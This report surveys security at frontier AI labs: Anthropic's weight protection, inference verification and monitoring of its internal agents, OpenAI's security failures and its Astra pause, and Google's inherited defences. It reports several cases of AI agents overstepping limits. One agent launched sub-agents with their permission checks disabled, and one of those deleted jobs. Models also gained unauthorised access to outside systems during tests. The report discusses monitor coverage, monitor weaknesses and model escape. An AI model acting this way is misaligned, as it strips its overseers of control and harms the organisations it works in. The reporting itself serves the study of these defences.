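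Here, a "sophisticated" insider is anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them, regardless of skill. The standard therefore excludes the people best placed to steal the weights. This exclusion made the standard easier to meet, though two-party control still applies to these insiders.

Critics outside the company have questioned whether Anthropic meets even the narrower version, because of its cloud partners. Anthropic's standard covers corporate espionage teams. Large technology firms host Claude, and their staff have physical access to the machines. Some of these firms also build competing models. The critics argue that if such a firm could extract the weights, Anthropic is not highly protected against a type of attacker its standard covers.

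An Anthropic employee replied in an online discussion that their impression was that the company was highly protected against the groups the standard covers and broadly in line with its letter and spirit. The employee included in those groups partners' staff who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The employee added that the decision belonged to others and that they did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They also said that a theft by an attacker outside the standard's scope could still count as a security incident.

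Anthropic formally answered the objection in the 2025 report, saying that partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, code review by several people, and approval for access to deployed models. Whether these would stop a determined cloud company depends on hardware settings and audit results that companies rarely publish. The critics have identified a real gap in the public evidence but have not shown that a partner could take the weights. Confidential computing would address much of the objection because it prevents a machine's operator from reading what the machine is processing. In February 2026, Anthropic still listed whether it could feasibly be used throughout model development as a question it might study.

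### The roadmap of February 2026

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap listed that question as a possible research project. Anthropic published the roadmap on 24 February 2026 with a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions of the policy had prescribed lists of controls for each level, which Anthropic later found "overly rigid". Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 label as a description, publishes regular Risk Reports, and sets public goals with dates.

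In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it hopes public goals will make departments work together on things none could do alone. It reserves the right to change the goals, but says it will try not to make one less ambitious merely because it cannot achieve it. It leaves some details out of the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the full text.

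One of the first goals was to start one to three "moonshot R&D" projects by 1 April. Anthropic explained that it might some day be a target for the world's best-resourced attackers and needed to explore promising but incomplete ideas. Its page *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording and lists seven candidate projects. The right-hand column below is a judgement about how each would fit the three kinds of work.

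| Candidate project | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| A small mock research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks | Adaptation, verging on research |
| A study of confidential computing for the whole of model development | Adaptation |
| An assessment of what AI security tools can already do | Known practice with new tools |
| A pilot of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs | Known practice |
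| A pilot in which all work with models goes through an interface, never through the raw weights | Adaptation |
| Software that learns normal behaviour on Anthropic's systems and flags anomalies | Adaptation |
| Identifying the most valuable algorithmic ideas and finding a way to protect them | Mostly known practice |

Most of these "moonshots" are less exotic than the name suggests. For example, RAND had recommended restricted interfaces to the weights at SL3, and Anthropic had planned in October 2024 to give researchers tools that did not need direct access to the weights. The 2026 pilot would have gone further by covering all internal research and training. Its place on the list suggests that a measure can be well understood for years before a lab is willing to require it of its researchers.

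By 2 April Anthropic had picked two projects, one of which was the mock research environment. Staff would simulate, on a very small scale, how the company's main work would run on isolated networks with only a few narrow remote connections and matching physical security. They would also estimate how much productivity the company would lose. The first phase, due on 15 May, was an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

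The other project was "provable inference", a way to show that a given set of weights had produced a given output. It had not been among the seven candidates. Anthropic wanted a prototype by 30 September.

### The decision of 5 May

Ten days before the inventory was due, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September and moved the resources to a goal called "Leveling up across the board". The deadline for provable inference did not change.

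"Leveling up" is baseline hardening, meant to make it harder for attackers to reach Anthropic's weights or interfere with training. Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of its listed security improvements by 1 July 2027. It argues that security depends on the weakest link, so it has to get many small things right. When it moved the resources, it did not expect to finish within a few months, but it expected significant progress and judged that this would improve safety more than keeping to the original order.

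The reasoning is sound for immediate risk, because a thief can exploit the gaps in existing defences today and a small mock environment protects nothing by itself.

The argument against the decision is that isolated networks need different buildings, equipment and working habits, which take a long time to change, and that an organisation that starts its inventory later will probably finish everything else later too. Anthropic thinks it plausible that by early 2027 its AI systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers, and those are the systems a thief would gain most from stealing.

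Anthropic was also cautious because its initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". If it is right, the most powerful models may arrive before the protection that RAND recommends against the strongest states. But discussions are weak evidence, and the postponed inventory was meant to provide something better. Anthropic acknowledged this by keeping the project, which it hoped would lead to "a more confident and grounded view".

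Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change respected Anthropic's promise about ambition. The company presented the change as a matter of priorities. It pushed the date back by four and a half months and announced the new date before missing the old one.

### The mock research environment

On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. Its staff had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss in productivity. They had also examined which systems would take longest to change before the company could work behind an air gap, listed the controls it would need, and begun adding some of them to its real systems.

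The April plan had included physical security to match the isolated networks, but Anthropic says it focused on other work instead. Someone who gets into the building could use a storage device or a hidden transmitter to attack an isolated network without an internet connection. The prototype therefore tested whether researchers could work on isolated networks more than whether those networks would keep out a state attacker.

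The update also gives no figure for lost productivity, which is probably what other labs would most like to know. RAND's experts disagreed about how badly strict limits would hurt normal work, and a measurement from a working lab could help settle this. A company might accept isolation fairly soon if researchers lost 5% of their output, but a loss of half would be a reason to wait for better tools, or for a government to impose the same limits on every competitor.

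Anthropic now plans to deploy inference systems, which run finished models, in isolated environments "in the near future". This sounds more confident than its view in May, but the two statements may concern different things. An inference system has one narrow job, so it needs far fewer connections than researchers do. And a system that serves customers over the internet cannot have a true air gap, so "isolated" may mean something weaker.

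### Inference verification

The other project addresses tampering, which RAND's scale does not cover. Anthropic fears that very sophisticated attackers might break in and modify a trained model to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals.

A simple defence is to sign every message. A digital signature is a short code that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key, and the code no longer matches if anyone changes the message. Signing protects text as it travels between machines, but it does not prove which model wrote the text, because a tampered model on a machine that holds the key would still produce valid signatures.

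To find out which weights are in use, a checker can rerun a sample of prompts on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. A model normally picks each token partly at random, so the checker has to know what the random choices were. Chips can also round numbers slightly differently depending on their design and on what else they are processing, so the checker has to tolerate small differences. An attacker may try to keep any deviations within that tolerance. Other methods rely on hardware that certifies which software it has loaded, or on mathematical proofs of the whole calculation, which generally require far too much computation for large models.

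By October Anthropic had a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It did not disclose the method or an error rate. It had also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because there are several ways to be confident in the integrity of a model's output and the old name suggested a narrower approach than Anthropic thought necessary.

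While building the prototype, the team began signing all of Anthropic's internal token traffic. The signatures have exposed one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. This is modest but useful evidence that the check works on real traffic and can detect a discrepancy nobody planted. It is little evidence of how the check would perform against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to defeat it.

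Verification also needs a clean reference copy. If someone poisons the training data, the finished model will have a hidden behaviour from the start, and every output will match the corrupted weights. The method can show that a model has not changed since training, but not that the training was sound.

It may also make model weights harder to steal. The weak point of bandwidth limits on serving clusters is that a thief could smuggle weights out among the answers. This would be harder if the company could confirm that every outgoing message was a genuine answer. Anthropic gives the integrity of its models as the aim and has not claimed this benefit.

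This work is the closest thing to research that Anthropic has described in its security programme. Signatures are an old technique, but there is no published standard for verifying the weights behind a commercial model's answers at full scale. In its roadmap of 5 May, Anthropic (2026) listed two security goals, the research projects and the hardening. Since 19 October, only the hardening remains a current goal, with datacenter physical security and platform security added. Both additions matter more as Anthropic builds its own datacenters. The company says it is still working on isolated environments, but that work no longer has a public deadline.

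### Watching people and AI agents

By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to move towards "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development, a goal the roadmap lists as cross-cutting. It would keep central records of all critical development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

Central logs are known practice. The adaptation is in their scope and in using a model to read more records than a human team could. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic described its progress in monitoring Claude Code, the tool in which Claude writes and runs programs for its staff. For more than 90% of employees, a supervising model examined at least 10% of code edits and commands, along with the steps that led to them. It raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Another model removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher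 read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

Anthropic tested the supervisor on artificial examples of subtle attacks, and it caught 91% of 187 in one set and 98% of 46 in another. The company called this an early pilot evaluation. The attacks in the larger set came from an older and weaker model, and an agent that knew about the supervisor might be better at avoiding it. Ordinary human review was a weak check because most users let Claude Code make changes and run simple commands without asking for approval, and those who did review commands had grown used to finding nothing wrong.

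Anthropic published a second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the document, monitoring coverage now differed greatly by type of traffic. One monitor covered all the outputs of common agent tools that included extended reasoning. A stronger monitor, which also processed the prompts, covered 25% of the important actions taken through common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal tool-use traffic. At the 0.2% rate, an agent that took 100 harmful actions, each sampled independently, would have about an 18% chance of having at least one reviewed.

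In one accident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor automatically monitored this employee's use of AI. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass, but it still does not monitor every employee or every use of sensitive clusters.

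Greater coverage would leave other problems. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by the August report. The company also admits that the monitoring can be disabled in simple ways. A complete central record of AI development would also be worth stealing, since it would contain many of the company's training methods.

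Recording more activity is an engineering task, but recognising harmful intent in a model that knows it is being observed is still a research problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic argues that it would probably detect and limit such an escape. Mowshowitz replies that if its most capable internal model did escape, there would be no reason to presume the damage would be small.

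### What Anthropic conceded in August

In the August report, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders, and states with new chains of zero-day attacks, from what ASL-3 is meant to withstand. In February it had said that stopping these attackers would need security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it added, according to the blog summary, that no frontier model developer met that bar. Anthropic cannot know its competitors' defences in detail, but the December ratings of SL3 or just below for Anthropic and OpenAI are at least consistent with the claim.

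Anthropic expects its security work to get harder, for reasons that apply to other labs too. New computing capacity comes from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. Attackers can also use AI models, which are improving faster than defences. Finally, stealing Claude's weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic checks its customers more carefully and makes it harder to train a copy from Claude's answers.

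Anthropic's August Risk Report lists ten security controls, and the public version redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six. The only visible redaction in February's list of ten concerned two-party control. The additional redactions might reflect new weaknesses or more caution about what to publish. An outside reviewer with access to the full text could tell which. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of the Risk Reports, but it did not request one for the August report.

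Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of these incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

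The report also disclosed an intrusion by a few contractors at data-labelling companies. They exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), this access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get any model weights or customer data, or enter Anthropic's core networks.

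This may be the incident that Bloomberg reported in April, but the accounts do not match in every detail. As Fortune (2026) retold it, a group that included a contractor for Anthropic guessed where Mythos Preview was located, using information leaked earlier from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly used the model continuously after its release, though not for cyberattacks, and kept its access. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems.

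Anthropic responded quickly, but it learned of the problem from an outside tip after the problem had lasted for weeks. In another failure on its human feedback platforms, where contractors write and rate conversations with Claude, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside companies used the platforms for 11 months without the biological filters. Anthropic concedes that its February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. It also thinks that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April. Screening contractors, giving them narrow permissions, replacing keys and watching how people use them are all known practice for defending against such a hire.

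## OpenAI: staff warnings, tighter controls and a security reorganisation

In May 2024, the same month RAND named its seven priorities for labs, OpenAI proposed six security measures in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The company explained that model weights are harder to protect than some other valuable files because they have to be online for customers and researchers to use them. A cryptocurrency key, by contrast, can stay on a device that never connects to the internet.

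OpenAI said that all six measures built on existing ideas, but that applying them to advanced AI would take research and investment. The measures differ considerably in how much of the solution existed in 2024.

| Measure | What OpenAI had in mind | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | Weights stay encrypted until they reach an approved chip | Adaptation |
| Network and tenant isolation | Sensitive work runs cut off from the internet and out of reach of the cloud company's staff | Adaptation |
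| Datacenter operations and physical security | Fortification, two-person rules, bans on storage devices, remote "kill switches" | Known practice, except the kill switches and similar ideas |
| AI-specific audits | Existing security standards, with new ones for AI | Known practice, then adaptation |
| AI for cyber defence | Models read security records that human analysts could not get through | Known practice with new tools |
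| Resilience, redundancy and research | Overlapping controls, and attempts to defeat the other five measures | Known practice and research |

Under the first measure, each chip would have its own cryptographic identity and could prove that it was genuine. The lab would encrypt the weights so that only chips it had approved could decrypt them, and a thief who copied the files from a storage server could not use them. OpenAI called the technology nascent, noted that the equivalent for ordinary processors had had flaws, and said success was "far from given".

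The most speculative idea was the kill switch, which would isolate a datacenter or wipe its data if somebody broke in. An attacker who took control of the switch could destroy a lab's work without stealing anything, so it would need strong protection of its own.

### What became of the proposals

OpenAI already had some of the controls in June 2024, when it published *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a description of how it protected its training clusters. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, researchers got narrow, temporary access through an in-house tool called AccessManager. Access to unreleased weights needed approval from several people, and OpenAI restricted outbound traffic. Anthropic announced similar controls a year later.

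Of the six measures, AI for cyber defence has made the most visible progress. In October 2025 OpenAI released Aardvark, an AI agent that finds software flaws, confirms them and helps to fix them. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* presented it as a product for other companies, and in March 2026 it became part of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. By August 2026 OpenAI's own security staff were using AI to sort almost all initial alarms before a human analyst saw them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), and to search the company's systems for routes an attacker might take. People still made the decisions with serious consequences.

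Isolation came back as a requirement in 2026, after a failure. OpenAI's two main posts about securing its work on new models, published in August and September 2026, mention neither trusted computing nor kill switches. OpenAI may have made progress on both in private, but the two proposals, which needed the most new technology, have produced the fewest public results.

OpenAI cites the 2024 list again in a security paper for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments. The paper also says that some advanced models may carry risks that rule out deploying them in certain places. That would let OpenAI keep a model out of a datacenter it could not secure well enough.

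### The restrictions of 2025

OpenAI reportedly tightened its internal rules in mid-2025. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*, which relied on a TechCrunch article, the company limited which employees could see or discuss sensitive projects. Previously, only staff with prior approval could talk about an earlier model, o1, in shared parts of the office. OpenAI also moved some proprietary technology to offline computers, introduced fingerprint scans at its offices and hired more security staff.

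Its network rules changed to "deny by default", so that a computer could contact an outside address only if someone had approved the connection.

These are all known practices, most of which governments have used for decades. RAND later recommended this kind of compartmentalisation for training methods.

The rules followed the release of a competing model by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had reportedly used distillation to copy OpenAI's technology. Offline computers and fingerprint scanners don't prevent distillation, since anyone who can question a model can collect its answers. They make more sense as protection against spies and employees who leak information. According to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI has said it also has "dedicated threat intelligence and insider-risk programs" for those threats.

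### What employees warned about

Some employees had complained about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter whom Reuters cited in a November 2026 investigation published by NDTV. They took their concerns to top managers and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

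In 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. Jackson (2024), citing a New York Times report in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, wrote that executives told staff and the board about the breach but did not tell the public or the police. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing about customers and did not seem to work for a foreign government.

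Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the breach. He later said OpenAI had fired him after he raised his concerns with the board. OpenAI denied this and disagreed with his description of its security. It told Reuters the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This makes the breach look smaller, but it also fits the employees' main complaint, because the hacker reportedly took details about GPT-4 that every employee could presumably have read.

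The complaint about wide access also covered OpenAI's code, most of which was in a single repository, or "monorepo". Anybody who could open it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Large software companies often organise code this way because it makes sharing and updating easier. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have put off a thief, but an AI agent can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain model weights or critical details of its models.

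In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron, with help from an Anthropic model, reached OpenAI's monorepo by taking over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. They used one flaw in OpenAI's help forum and another in its login system. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) says they got from the first discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours. To prove they had access, they proposed a harmless change to the code and then stopped. OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after their report. The episode does not show that a thief could have taken model weights, and the researchers deliberately avoided reading anything sensitive. But the accounts could also have been connected to employees' emails and Slack messages, so one stolen login could have exposed those as well as code.

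Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, reported that two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. They sent the emails months before OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no extra protection followed. The New York Times saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than recollection alone.

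Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. A sandbox is a closed environment that should stop a program from affecting anything outside it. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and OpenAI did not always check whether the changes had opened a way in or out.

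OpenAI disputes that it neglected security. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She described security as "a matter of national importance" and said the company's recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". OpenAI also said its approach was strong under Dane Stuckey, who became chief information security officer in October 2024. It said it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviewed its internal tools regularly.

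Some of the complaints may therefore be out of date. Former employees know best how things worked when they were there, and people unhappy with a company are more likely to talk to reporters. But the word "now" is a partial admission that the complaint about reviews was right, and the monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 is a further one.

### Security as a condition for research

Two events changed OpenAI's rules that summer. In July, during a test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early signs that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

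On 7 August OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

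From then on, a researcher who wanted to train or test Astra first needed an environment that met the new requirements. OpenAI, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), described them on 18 August:

- Code that a model writes has to run in a stronger sandbox.
- Higher-risk work is cut off from the internet by several controls, so that breaking one does not open a way out.
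- Fewer people and programs have permanent access, and OpenAI has removed shared services that might be vulnerable.
- Automated systems monitor what the model does with its tools.

The first three are known practices that OpenAI had to adapt to its clusters. OpenAI had described temporary access for researchers in 2024 and reportedly denied outside connections by default in 2025. Yet in August 2026 it was still reducing permanent access, and some of its research runs had been able to use tools that could reach the internet. The earlier measures must have had exceptions or applied only to certain systems.

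Monitoring is closer to research. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful AI investigators, which check the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alarm concerns a critical boundary, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

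If OpenAI only just meets both limits, a model could carry on for an hour. At 1 gigabit per second, it could copy out 450 gigabytes in that time, so the monitoring depends on the network controls to keep any transfer slow. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. The company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The two employees who emailed executives were right, at least in general terms, when they complained about gaps in the monitoring of tests.

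OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Other work on Astra waited until engineers had moved it to the new environments, and safety research went first. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments. By then it had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and announced that it would release the model soon, with its most advanced cyber abilities going first to a small group of testers.

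### A quarter of the engineers

Also in August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter cited by Reuters. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* gives the same share but calls them "product" engineers. The terms can mean different jobs, since production engineers usually keep live systems running and product engineers build features. Neither account gives the number of engineers reassigned.

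According to India TV, the engineers used Codex to analyse reported flaws, reproduce them in a controlled setting and write fixes. These steps are known practice, carried out unusually quickly. A large group of engineers can clear a backlog in a few weeks, but somebody then has to stop a new one from forming, and engineers who return to their old jobs will again have product deadlines.

OpenAI calls such an effort a "sprint". On 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment on its investigation, OpenAI announced that it was planning another. It said that researchers from the security company Cathedral would join its own staff in using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. A few days earlier, Cathedral had said that it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said that the data accessed included some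 business contacts and basic account records.

Who leads the security work may matter as much as how many people do it. Employees told the New York Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. Reuters reported that Sottiaux had recently taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. A security chief often cannot order engineers to drop other work. An executive who runs product development can, but also has more reason to want them to return to it.

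### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged in behind a television in a room where executives discussed research, products and dealings with governments. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

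National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, the device had probably been there since about 28 September. It was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. Alfozan had no permission to enter the room, but cameras allegedly showed him near it several times and, on 5 October, inside it, checking behind the television. Security staff found a similar device in his bag later that day.

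Prosecutors also say that he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' locations and their meetings with Saudi officials. If so, the tool made a spy's preparation easier by gathering information the company had left open to its staff. A company needs to limit what each employee may see and ensure that its internal search tools respect those limits.

It is unclear whether any government was involved. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who offered him a place in a new AI venture. But the complaint does not allege spying, and in a later filing prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both. Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh and that a judge refused to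 release him because he might flee. His lawyers disputed the flight risk, saying he was working towards US citizenship and had a citizenship interview in November. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that he was free on bond by 25 November.

OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and dismissed the engineer (Lacsina, *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*). It said it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data (UA.News, *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*). A recorder in a meeting room could capture plans and training ideas, but not weights. If the dates are right, OpenAI found the device within about two days, using physical checks and cameras that any company could have.

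### Paying outsiders to find weaknesses

OpenAI also funds security research outside the company. Its Cybersecurity Grant Program aims to help defenders by applying AI to their work. In 2024 OpenAI invited applications on the six infrastructure measures as well, so a grant could have funded work on confidential computing or datacenter security.

By mid-2025 the programme had funded 28 projects. According to TechRadar, their subjects include prompt injection (hidden instructions that trick a model), secure code generation, and defences that work without human help. All three could benefit OpenAI. Prompt injection is the most directly relevant, because an outsider could use it to turn one of the company's own agents against it. But it is unclear how many of the 28 projects concern OpenAI's defences, and none of the three subjects is mainly about protecting weights from theft. The programme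 looks more like support for cybersecurity in general than a research arm of OpenAI's security team.

The same is true of a much larger offer in November 2026. India TV reported that OpenAI would provide $1 billion of subsidised access to its models over six months to organisations such as those that protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's bug bounty is aimed at its own systems. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for its July finding, noting that the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's side because the bounty rules excluded tests on the forum. In November, OpenAI raised the maximum for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The higher reward may attract better researchers, but only if OpenAI acts on their reports. Hacktron praised the company's quick response, but other researchers told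 the New York Times that it had at first disregarded them. Bounties mostly turn up mistakes in existing systems and seldom lead to new kinds of defence.

### Does speed win over security?

OpenAI has slowed its work for security, which contradicts a literal reading of Will DePue's claim that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. DePue, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2026. In August the company delayed its most advanced model, stopped some training for two weeks and gave up computing power for monitoring. It said the new requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but did not quantify either. It paused work again in September after another incident.

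Before the July attack, two employees asked for better monitoring, and executives told them the schedule came first. After the attack, OpenAI introduced better monitoring and accepted delays to the schedule. The risk had already existed, but by August officials, customers and competitors had seen what could happen.

Two of OpenAI's decisions suggest that a threshold in a written policy can slow a company down without a disaster. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of test results, before the model was known to have harmed anyone, and Astra had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it was following the same principle as in June 2025, when it added security controls as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology. However, the Astra decision came only weeks after the attack, so it is impossible to know how strictly OpenAI would have applied the policy if the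 attack had not happened.

The pauses are also limited evidence about OpenAI's protection against theft, because it stopped work mainly to prevent its models from escaping, while many of the staff warnings were about foreign governments gaining access. Isolated networks help with both problems. But a sandbox does not stop employees from reading code for projects they don't work on, and OpenAI is not known to have halted any training to fix that. According to the December report, OpenAI's protection of weights was still at or just below SL3.

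The 2025 restrictions are probably the best evidence that OpenAI will give up some speed to stop spies. Researchers who aren't allowed to discuss a project with colleagues nearby will sometimes repeat work or miss a mistake, and OpenAI reportedly accepted that drawback a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

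## Google: an AI lab inside a cloud company

Google DeepMind could build on the existing security of its parent company, Google, which was defending search, email and a cloud business against criminals and states long before it trained large language models. Google also designs many of its own servers and chips and runs its own datacenters, where it hosts other companies' models alongside its own.

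### What the lab inherits

A break-in shaped much of Google's present security system. In January 2010, Google disclosed that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. It then rebuilt staff access around a model called BeyondCorp, which it began to describe publicly in 2014. BeyondCorp was an early large-scale example of zero trust. NIST published guidance on zero trust in 2020, so the approach that took Google years to engineer is now known practice.

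Google also fits its servers with its own security chip, Titan, which checks a machine's startup software before other software can run. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it has fewer suppliers to trust, although other firms still manufacture the chips. Anthropic, by comparison, has advertised for someone to start its hardware checks. For sensitive jobs in Google's datacenters, a second engineer must review the code and an approved system must build it.

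Google also has a Threat Intelligence Group, which follows hacking groups around the world, including those that use Google's products. In a report quoted on the link blog skybrian, the group described how state hackers from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used Gemini, Google's AI model, in late 2025, and said it had not yet seen them achieve breakthrough capabilities. Google also runs Project Zero, a team that a young lab could hardly justify paying for. Founded in 2014, it looks for zero-days in any widely used software, including competitors' products, and normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

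Google says it protects model weights with this shared infrastructure. The lab's security leadership is also involved in safety policy. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, John Flynn, DeepMind's head of security and privacy, co-wrote the announcement of the framework's 2025 version.

Most of the security that Google's AI lab inherits from the wider company is known practice, at a scale and maturity that other labs lack. It works best against outsiders, because an employee with a valid login and an approved laptop passes the checks that stop a stranger.

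### The theft by Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, one such employee, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software to make graphics processors (GPUs) more efficient for machine learning. Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he stole confidential information about GPUs, TPUs and the SmartNIC cards used in Google's networks. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) reports that he took more than 2,000 pages. The charges concerned know-how for building and running AI supercomputers, not model weights.

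According to the indictment of March 2024, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He started in May 2022 and continued for about a year without anyone noticing. In early December 2023, Google detected him uploading more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. Meanwhile, a colleague was scanning his badge at a Google building in the US to make it look as if he was working there.

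Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of that month, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI company. It locked his laptop and searched his network activity logs, which had contained records of the uploads all along.

Slowing outbound data would have achieved nothing here. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to roughly 6 megabytes, which takes only 48 seconds to send even at 1 megabit per second. The controls that might have worked are different ones, and all of them are known practice:

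- blocking uploads from company laptops to personal accounts, including accounts on Google's own cloud
- giving each engineer only the documents that his or her work requires
- comparing badge records with the places from which people log in
- searching a suspect's full history after the first alarm, before accepting an explanation.

A background check at hiring would probably have missed Ding, because the copying began three years after he joined. Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* that Ding was secretly working with two companies based in China. Continuous vetting, which Anthropic has considered piloting, might have detected this work.

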